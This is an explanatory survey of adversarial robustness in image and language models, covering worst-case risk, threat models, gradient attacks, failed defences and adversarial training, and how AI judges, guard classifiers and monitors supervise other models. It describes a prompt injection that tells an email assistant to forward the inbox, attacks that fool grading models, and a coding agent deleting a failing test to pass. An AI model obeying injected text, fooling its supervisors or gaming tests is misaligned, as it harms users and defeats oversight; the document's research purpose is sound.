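# Adversarial robustness of language and vision models, and what it means for AI supervision of AI

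## What worst-case robustness means and where AI supervises AI

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct or permitted outputs when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. These adversarial inputs usually come from a computer search. Researchers knew of the problem in spam filters by 2004. From 2013 they studied it in neural networks that classify images, where a change too small for a person to notice can alter the label. Language models have the same kind of weakness to varying degrees, as do systems built on them that read images or operate a computer. The subject is partly one of computer security, but it also matters for AI safety because developers increasingly use one model to train, grade or monitor another.

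Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. A brief by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a network trained on black-and-white pictures of cats and dogs. It will probably work on colour pictures, but it will certainly not recognise a fish. That failure is easy to foresee, but people cannot always predict which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model. Adversarial inputs are the extreme case, since an altered photograph can look to a person just like thousands of others that the model classifies correctly.

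### Average risk and worst-case risk

If a model is wrong on 1 input in 100,000, a test on 10,000 random inputs will show no errors about nine times out of ten. Someone who can try five million random inputs should find about fifty errors, and a search that uses each answer to pick the next input can find errors much sooner. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, in which a system fails one time in a billion and a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure. Ordinary use can also expose rare errors, because deployed models process billions of queries a day, while test sets for language models typically hold hundreds to thousands (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*).

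The mathematics needs only one new step. Write $f$ for the model, $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer and $L(f(x),y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse (in the simplest case, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). The average risk, or expected risk, is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs that the model ordinarily meets. The worst-case risk puts a maximum inside the average:

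$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)} L(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for $x$. The worst-case risk is the average, over all test images, of the model's highest loss on any allowed version of each image. With the 0-or-1 loss, this is the share of images that have at least one allowed version the model gets wrong. So a classifier can have an average risk of 1% and a worst-case risk of 100% if every image has at least one such version.

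(The names vary. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the second quantity "adversarial risk" and keep "worst-case risk" for the largest loss on any input whatever, which is at least as large and even harder to compute.)

Averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs is enough to estimate the average risk. Sampling does not work for the maximum risk, because the worst input may be such a tiny part of the set that a sample can miss it, and this causes most of the difficulties in the field.

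### What the attacker may change

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, what they know about the model and how many attempts they have. It must also define success, for example as causing any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claimed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker who may replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog will always change the label, but this tells us nothing about the model's robustness.

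For images the usual limit is a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a stated distance $\epsilon$ of the original. Two distances are common. The first is the largest change to any single pixel value,

$$\|x'-x\|_\infty=\max_i |x'_i-x_i|\le\epsilon,$$

and the second is the Euclidean distance,

$$\|x'-x\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}\le\epsilon.$$

The two limits allow different changes to an image. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to between 0 and 1. Under a limit of 8/255 on the largest change, the attacker can change every number by up to about 0.03. Under a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the attacker can change a single number by half its range, or all 3,072 by about 0.009 each.

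Real attackers need not respect such limits. Someone trying to get a malicious program past a detector can rewrite as much of it as they like, as long as it still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge this but still defend the norm ball, arguing that a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. Passing the test is therefore necessary for robustness but not sufficient, which seems the right way to read every result on norm balls.

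### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the missing ball

Attacks on language models come in two main kinds, distinguished by who the attacker is. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party and the user is the victim. The attacker hides an instruction in material the model reads, and the instruction turns the model away from the user's task. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message might tell the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace this weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel.

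People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. The software developer Willison (2024) complained on his blog that he kept seeing "prompt injection" where the writer meant jailbreaking. The NIST taxonomy adds slightly to the confusion because it also includes "direct" prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker, and labels the email case "indirect". Without an adjective, "prompt injection" usually means the third-party attack, as it does in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025).

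Text has no equally natural norm ball. The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, since adding "not" reverses a sentence, while a complete paraphrase may preserve its meaning. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a deeper reason why a norm ball doesn't suit jailbreaks. The right label for an image depends on the image, so altering a picture of a cat is only an interesting attack if the result still shows a cat, and the ball is a rough way of ensuring that. A rule such as "never give instructions for a bomb" applies whatever the input is. Any text that elicits the instructions is therefore a successful attack, however little it resembles other text, so researchers almost always leave the attacker's choice of text unlimited.

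Even then, researchers have to rule out some attacks by hand. If a user pastes in a harmful passage and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user gains nothing. Rando and colleagues see no universal standard for which inputs should count as attacks.

They also report two opposing views. One is that jailbreaks should be easier to stop than adversarial images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in all cases, without working out when they are appropriate. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so "never produce this" is itself hard to define. The other view is that the field has finally moved from a toy problem to the real security problem, and could have set artificial limits on text, such as a fixed-length prefix, if it had wanted them. This may well be true, but the field still lacks a fixed problem on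 which to compare two defences, which the norm ball provided.

### What the attacker knows and can spend

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the output would shift with a small change to each part of the input. The attacker can then follow the gradients towards an error. At the second level, the attacker can only send inputs but sees the model's scores for each possible label or next word, and can use them to check whether an attempt came closer to an error. At the third level, the attacker sees only the final label or text. Attacks at the second and third levels are both called black-box. NIST uses "grey-box" for cases between white-box and black-box, such as when the attacker knows the model's design but not its weights.

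Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker has complete knowledge of the defence. They take this from cryptography, where a system should stay safe even when everything except the key is public. In principle, a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box one, but the reverse does not hold. If the weights are open, an attacker can also retrain the model, which no limit on inputs would prevent.

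An attacker's budget of queries and computation matters as much as its access to the model. One well-known automatic attack on language models sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, about 256,000 in all, to optimise an addition of only 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large budget because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day should not count as secure in the cryptographer's sense. A company that runs a chatbot may reasonably care about the amount of computation as well. Limiting the number of queries makes some attacks harder, though an attacker may still develop an attack on another model and then use it on the chatbot.

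### Measures, and why a failed attack proves little

Three accuracy figures recur for classifiers. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the attacks that the testers tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly with a guarantee that no change within a stated distance alters the answer. For the same test inputs and the same set of allowed changes they come in a fixed order:

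$$\text{certified}\;\le\;\text{true worst-case}\;\le\;\text{robust}\;\le\;\text{clean}.$$

If a classifier had 95% clean, 60% robust and 40% certified accuracy (invented numbers), its true worst-case accuracy would lie somewhere between 40% and 60%. Better attacks can narrow that range from above, and better proofs from below.

The upper figure has often been badly wrong. With a limit of 8/255 on each value, a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ allowed versions, a number of nearly 3,800 digits, and an attack tries a few thousand of them at most. Uesato and colleagues define a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the difference between the true worst-case risk and the risk that the attack measures. A defence can score well because it leaves few adversarial inputs, or because it leaves many but makes them hard to find, for example by making the gradients useless to a search that follows them.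 When Uesato and colleagues switched to a search that needs no gradients, the accuracy of one image defence fell from 75% to 0%.

According to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021), 13 defences were reported to be more robust than they were, even though they came out after researchers had published guidelines for such tests. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it requires showing that no attack works. Without a proof, the best evidence is the failure of a serious adaptive attack, one that the tester designs or tunes against the particular defence. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the tester is.

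For language models the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack targets on which the attacker gets the output it wants. This rate is harder to interpret than accuracy. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens the way people use it to a drug trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. One difficulty is that the rate depends on the number of tries. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same input can fail once and succeed later. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, then at least one of $n$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so an attack that works 2% of the time works at least once in 100 tries about 87% of the time. Both 2% and 87% are correct success rates for the same attack on the same model. The choice of targets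 also affects the rate.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. A wrong label on a picture of a cat is easy to spot, but "harmful" has no formal definition, and Rando and colleagues note that people without expert knowledge struggle to tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Early studies searched the reply for set phrases, while later ones mostly use another language model to judge it. Many such set-ups count every reply that is not a refusal as a success, including useless ones, and a strong attack may fool the grading model along with the target. In the extreme case, a defence could use the same grading model as its filter and get a perfect score by construction.

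### Models that supervise other models

The grading model in those tests is an AI supervisor, which means any model whose judgement people use to train, score, filter or watch another model. Four kinds matter here.

A reward model predicts which answers people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model on their choices. The developers then train a chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For example, raters might choose between two drafts of a polite letter to a landlord, and the reward model then scores many letters that no person reads.

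An AI judge is a language model that has been instructed in writing or specially trained to grade the output of other models. For example, an airline can check whether a new version of its customer-service bot is better than the old one by having a judge grade 5,000 replies from each overnight. The distinction between a judge and a reward model is not sharp, since developers can also train a model on a judge's grades.

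A guard classifier checks another model's inputs or outputs and can block them. In a homework helper for schoolchildren, it might block a question about making explosives before the question reaches the main model. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool these classifiers too, and that a classifier may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

A monitor watches an agent, which is a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. For example, a coding agent asked to fix a failing test might delete the test instead. An action monitor reads each command and raises an alarm at the deletion. A reasoning monitor reads the text the agent writes before acting, where the plan to delete the test may appear earlier.

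These supervisors' verdicts affect what other models learn, which versions a company releases and what an agent may do, so an input that fools a supervisor can do harm well beyond one wrong answer. Training a model to raise a supervisor's score can find such inputs without a human attacker, because the training searches for outputs that the supervisor scores highly.

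## Small changes that fool image classifiers, from 2013

Two groups published attacks on neural networks in 2013, with different aims. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues studied how well malware detectors hold up against someone trying to evade them. These detectors give each file a score and flag it if the score is above zero. The attack repeatedly makes a small change to the file's features in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a change takes the features further from the original than a preset limit, the attack moves them back to that limit.

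They tried this on malicious PDF files, using detectors that count the keywords describing a file's structure. Deleting parts of a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attack could only add keywords. Five to ten additions were enough to get nearly every malicious file past a linear detector. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker had no copy of the detector and instead used a substitute, trained on 100 files that were labeled by querying the real one.

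The neural networks in this test seemed much more robust because their score was almost flat for most malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow and stopped. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the search could continue and the networks failed far more often.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were studying image classifiers and had no particular attacker in mind. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output $l$:

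$$\min_r \|r\|_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m,$$

where $m$ is the number of pixel values. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, but an approximate search found a change that was hard to see for every image they tried, on every network. In one demonstration AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled a whole series of altered photographs "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image.

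This was surprising because the networks did well on new images, and people had assumed that such networks would also give nearly identical pictures the same label. Random noise had not revealed the problem. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely legible, but a classifier got 51% of them right. Changes chosen to fool the classifier, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

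To test whether the errors were peculiar to one network, Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They altered test images to fool a network trained on the first half, then showed them to a network of the same design trained on the second. The second network got 5.9% wrong, against 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. The effect was small, but when they enlarged the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, while noise of that size caused only 2.7%. Researchers call it transfer when changes made to fool one model also fool another. Because of transfer, an attacker can often develop an attack on their own model and use it on someone else's, as Biggio and colleagues had done with their substitute detector.

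### From one gradient step to many

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, which is easiest to understand for a linear classifier. Such a classifier multiplies each input value $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$ and adds up the results. Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$. The best attack raises every value that has a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and lowers every value that has a negative weight by $\epsilon$. If there are $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$, the score moves by

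$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\, m\, n.$$

The limit $\epsilon$ applies to each value separately, so the total effect grows with the number of values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has $224\times224\times3=150{,}528$ values. With weights of size 0.01 and a change of 4/255 per value, the score can move by $150{,}528\times0.01\times4/255\approx23.6$, though no pixel changes visibly. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in logistic regression, a shift from $+10$ to $-13.6$ lowers the probability of "cat" from 99.995% to about one in 800,000.

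Random changes of the same size do almost nothing. If each value rises or falls by 4/255 at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by $\epsilon m\sqrt{n}\approx0.06$, which is 388 times less. (The example does assume that ordinary scores are not themselves in the hundreds. They are also sums over 150,528 values, so this depends on the weights and the images.)

A neural network is not linear, but for very small changes its loss behaves roughly as if it were, and the gradient then plays the part of the weights. The gradient-sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value and moves every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

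$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big).$$

This takes about as much computation as one step of ordinary training. With $\epsilon=0.25$ on handwritten digits, people can see the change but still read the digits easily. A strong network of the time misclassified 89.4% of these altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.1 in rescaled pixel units gave an error rate of 87.15%.

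A one-step attack is still fairly crude. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites error rates of about 63% to 69% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, when the limit on the change to each pixel ranged from 2 to 32 intensity levels. Raising the limit sixteenfold hardly helped the attack, probably because a gradient measured at the original image is a poor guide to the loss further away.

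Projected gradient descent, which Madry and others made the standard method in 2017, measures the gradient again after every small step. It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point inside the norm ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss and take a small step that raises the loss.
3. If the step has left the ball, project back to the nearest point inside it.
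4. Repeat the second and third steps, often 10 to 100 times.
5. Start again from other random points and keep any input that produces an error.

In symbols, with a limit on the largest change to any value, one round is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_\epsilon\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{(k)}),y)\big)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection. (*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the general form for other distances.) The projection is simple here. If a pixel value starts at 100 out of 255 and the limit is 8, the attack may move it anywhere from 92 to 108, and a step that takes it to 109 gets cut back to 108.

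The random starts matter because a search that only climbs can get stuck at a local maximum. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that lengthening an attack to 100 steps, without restarts, lowered one robustly trained network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside tester who ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts, on a subset of 1,000 images, lowered it to 52.9%.

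All these attacks use gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, but they adjust the input instead of the weights. Nicholas Carlini said in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." As a security researcher, he found this surprising because nobody can run gradient descent on an ordinary program to find its bugs.

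### Why such inputs exist

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial images form tiny pockets, too rare to appear in test sets but spread so densely that one lies near almost every image. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, so many small effects add up in a deep network as they do in the example above.

Their account predicts that plain linear classifiers should be just as fragile, and the error rate of one that distinguished 3s and 7s did rise from 1.6% to 99% under the gradient-sign attack. It also predicts that the direction of a change should matter more than the exact endpoint. They found that wrong labels persist over a wide range along the gradient-sign direction, which is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Finally, networks that learn similar weights should share errors.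 An attack on one member of a group of twelve networks still gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%, so averaging over many networks does not remove the problem.

Later tests cast doubt on the premise that networks are nearly linear. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces between an image and its altered version. If the linear account were strictly true, the two would lie on the same piece. They lay on different pieces, and there were more pieces in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. This may be too strict a test, because neighbouring pieces can have almost the same slope. But Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) also note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that some adversarial images violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers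 have not turned out to be more robust. Near-linearity seems a good explanation of why a single, easily computed step so often works, but it doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond to invisible patterns.

A second group of theories explains these errors by the number of dimensions itself. On this view, any classifier with even a small error rate will have errors close to most inputs. Suppose that inputs follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and that a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. A theorem about such distributions implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 from an error, whatever shape the region of errors has. A typical input has length $\sqrt{3072}\approx55$, so for at least half of inputs, a change of about 4% of that length is enough to cause an error.

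The theorem is correct, but photographs do not follow a normal distribution. Ilyas and colleagues reply that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, so a universal barrier can't fully explain why classifiers are vulnerable. Theorists are still working out when small damaging changes must exist. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) addresses this question for the type of network most common in vision.

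Networks may be vulnerable to these changes because they have seen too few examples. In 2018, Schmidt and others described a mathematical model in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) had given a related explanation, in which overfitting tilts the boundary between two classes until it runs close to the images. If so, stronger safeguards against overfitting should help. Both explanations suggest that the invisible changes carry no real information about the classes, and Ilyas and colleagues found a way to test that.

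They start from the observation that a classifier will use any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, and let a feature $\varphi$ be any function that turns an image into a number. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does so after the attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$:

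$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,\varphi(x)\big]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A cat's ears are probably robust in this sense. A faint texture that is common in photographs of cats may be useful but not robust, because the attacker can erase or reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues claim that standard image collections contain many such non-robust features and that attacks work by changing them.

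In their relabelling experiment, they altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. A photograph of a cat, for example, might be labelled "dog" although it still looked like a cat to any person. They then trained a new network on the altered photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first network, the new network should do no better than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10.

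In one version, they chose the new labels at random. In another, they gave each class the label of the next class on the list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and a network that relied on visible shapes would misclassify real photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026). The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

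| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Ilyas and colleagues, nine groups of ImageNet classes | Crawford and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered images, label of the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The new networks learned to recognise real dogs by training on pictures in which a person would see almost no dogs. It's hard to see how this could happen unless the invisible changes carry real information about the classes. This also explains why attacks transfer between networks, because two networks trained on similar data will pick up many of the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues checked this with five network designs and found that the designs that learned more from the relabelled images were also fooled more often by transferred attacks.

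They also built the opposite kind of training set, with images reconstructed to contain mainly the features a robust network uses. Ordinary training on these images gave 21.85% robust accuracy under a Euclidean limit of 0.5, compared with 0% for the original photographs. This result has held up less well. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, such a network kept only 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for the robust network. They think the new network rebuilds non-robust features from the reconstructed images, so filtering the data isn't enough to solve the problem.

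In 2019, Nakkiran raised the main objection to the feature account by constructing adversarial images that do not transfer to other networks and from which a new network learns almost nothing. Crawford and colleagues got the same result: new networks trained on their images reached 11.3% and 7.8% accuracy for the two ways of relabelling. They call such images adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular network. Flipping the picture, or slightly cropping, rotating or recolouring it, restored the correct label for about 86% of these bugs, but for fewer than 5% of ordinary adversarial images.

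To see how common bugs are, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts and measured how much an altered image changed the copies' average output. When changes were limited to 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks barely affected the copies. At a limit of 8/255, only 0.2% did. So the smallest changes often exploit bugs, while attacks at the sizes researchers usually test rely mostly on features that other networks share. This interpretation depends on retrained copies learning the same features, and Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that there is probably no sharp line between the two kinds of attack.

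Ilyas and colleagues had accepted from the start that bugs might exist alongside features. They also see their account as compatible with the one about data, since a network that must ignore many useful patterns learns less from each picture and needs more of them. Of the explanations so far, theirs has the best evidence. It also implies that better accuracy alone will not remove the problem, because the fragile patterns help make the networks accurate.

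### How the early defences failed

Researchers proposed defences almost as soon as the attacks appeared. One of the first was defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce a first network's output probabilities. Most attacks of the time barely worked against it. A stronger optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner still fooled it, according to *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020).

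Other researchers tried to detect and reject altered images instead of labeling them correctly. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. A detector is usually another model that outputs a score, so an attacker who knows about it can search for an image that both fools the classifier and gets a harmless score from the detector.

The best-known failure came a year later, when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading conference, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. All nine papers claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model, and none offered a proof. Seven of the defences hid their gradients, which kept gradient-based searches from finding adversarial images that still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one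 partially, within the limits each paper had set for the attacker.

They found three ways in which a defence can hide its gradients, and a way around each.

Some defences put a step with no usable slope in front of the network. An example would be a filter that rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels. A tiny change in a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Write the defended classifier as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ is the filter. Since the filter is meant to preserve the picture, $g(x)\approx x$, and the attacker can run the real filter when computing the output but treat its slope as 1 when computing the gradient:

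$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The result is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps.

Other defences add randomness, for example by resizing the image by a random amount before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages the gradient over many draws to find a change that works on average.

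A third kind runs the image through a long repeated computation, such as a search for the nearest "clean" image. Gradients through this computation can shrink to nothing or grow without limit. The attacker instead searches over a different set of variables, chosen so that the computation leaves any image they describe unchanged.

Four of the seven defences ended at 0% accuracy, and the other three at 5%, 9% and 55%. These figures are for each method alone, though some of the seven papers had combined theirs with training on adversarial images. The two defences that did not hide gradients both relied on such training, and they kept 47% and 15% accuracy under their respective limits.

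Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. A test is suspect if one big step works better than many small ones, if an attacker without full access to the model does better than one with it, or if random guessing finds adversarial images that a gradient search misses. It is also suspect if allowing larger changes to the image doesn't make attacks more successful, or if any attack fails when there is no limit on the changes.

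People kept missing such signs. In his talk, Carlini attacked a defence recently published at a leading computer security conference. The classifier was 92% accurate on unaltered images, and its accuracy rose to 100% when he ran the designers' own attack on a sample of images. He reasoned that if following the gradient in one direction made the classifier better, following it in the other should make it worse. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

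One response was to standardise the tests. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, so a tester can't weaken them by choosing a bad one. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses random search and needs no gradients, which makes it useful against defences that hide them. RobustBench, a public ranking from the same year, applies AutoAttack to submitted models under fixed limits on pixel changes, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10, so readers can compare figures from different papers. The best CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack, as plotted by Carlini, improved steadily until 2020 and then largely levelled off over the following four years.

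However, a fixed set of attacks can't prove that a defence is robust. Designers know which four attacks AutoAttack contains and can, deliberately or by accident, build a defence that resists those four but fails against a fifth. AutoAttack is also poorly suited to defences that use randomness or change the image before classifying it, which are the ones that most often hid their gradients in 2018. A high score under AutoAttack therefore shows only that a defence meets a minimum standard, and researchers now also expect it to be tested with an adaptive attack by someone who knows exactly how it works.

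## Adversarial training of vision models, from 2017

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presented the better of the two defences from 2018 that did not hide their gradients. The method is to attack the network throughout its training and teach it the right label for each attacked image. The leading defences of image classifiers still build on it.

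Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

The expression inside the minimum is the worst-case risk, where $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If training could reduce the worst-case risk to nearly zero, no allowed change would fool the network.

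### One training step

Neither problem has an exact solution for a neural network, so training alternates between approximate ones. With a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value, a typical step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of $N$ training images and add a random change within the limit to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run projected gradient descent for ten steps of 2/255, which gives a damaging change $\delta_i^*$ for each image $x_i$.
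3. Keep the correct labels and update the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.
4. Throw the attacked images away. The network has changed, so the next batch needs a new attack.

The update in the third step, in the notation of *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\nabla_\theta L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big),$$

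where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It treats $\delta_i^*$ as a constant, although the worst change depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions when the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds here, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

The inner attack accounts for most of the computation in adversarial training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that with ten attack steps, a training iteration takes nine times as much computation. A rough count gives nearly the same answer. An ordinary iteration runs the network forward, runs backward through the layers, and computes gradients for the weights, each of which takes about one unit of work. An attack step needs only the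 first two, so ten attack steps and one update take 23 units instead of 3. Many current methods add another pass over the unmodified images, which brings the ratio close to nine.

Training with one attack step takes much less computation than training with several, but a network can learn to resist a weak attack without becoming robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained with the gradient-sign method at larger attack sizes, the network overfitted to the narrow set of images that this method produces. It had no resistance to projected gradient descent and did poorly on unmodified images too. One-step training works better when the allowed changes are small, because the loss is then close to linear and one step finds nearly the same images as many steps would.

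Later one-step methods narrowed the difference without removing it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared one such method with ten-step training at four attack sizes on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. At the three smaller sizes, the one-step method's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the ten-step method's. At the largest, it fell to 0%, while ten-step training kept 4.13%.

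Mądry and colleagues tested whether their inner attack was strong enough by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The restarts produced many different altered images with very similar losses. The researchers concluded that other gradient-based attacks would probably not do much better. The failure to find a stronger attack is evidence for this conclusion but not a proof, which requires different methods.

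The conclusion of "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" has held up fairly well. The paper's CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. RobustBench later recorded 44.04% for the method under AutoAttack, so stronger attacks lowered its accuracy by less than two points. Many defences from the same period fell to zero accuracy under stronger attacks.

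Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Small networks that could learn to classify handwritten digits well from ordinary images gave every image the same label when trained on strongly attacked ones. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the boundary between classes, which has to be more complicated in a robust classifier because it must avoid a whole ball around each image.

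### TRADES, overfitting and extra data

The min-max objective trains only on attacked images and leaves accuracy on ordinary ones to follow. In 2019 Zhang and others proposed TRADES, which lets the trainer choose the balance. They split robust error into two parts. One is the share of images that the network gets wrong without any attack, and the other is the share that it gets right but that lie within the attacker's reach of a wrong answer. The training loss has a term for each:

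$$L(f(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big).$$

KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term penalises the network when its answer changes under attack, whether or not the original answer was right, and a larger $\beta$ gives stability more weight relative to accuracy. On RobustBench, TRADES had about two points lower clean accuracy than the original method with the same type of network (84.92% against 87.14%), but about nine points higher robust accuracy (53.08% against 44.04%). Its 46.92% robust error splits into 15.08% ordinary mistakes and 31.84% correct answers that an attack could change.

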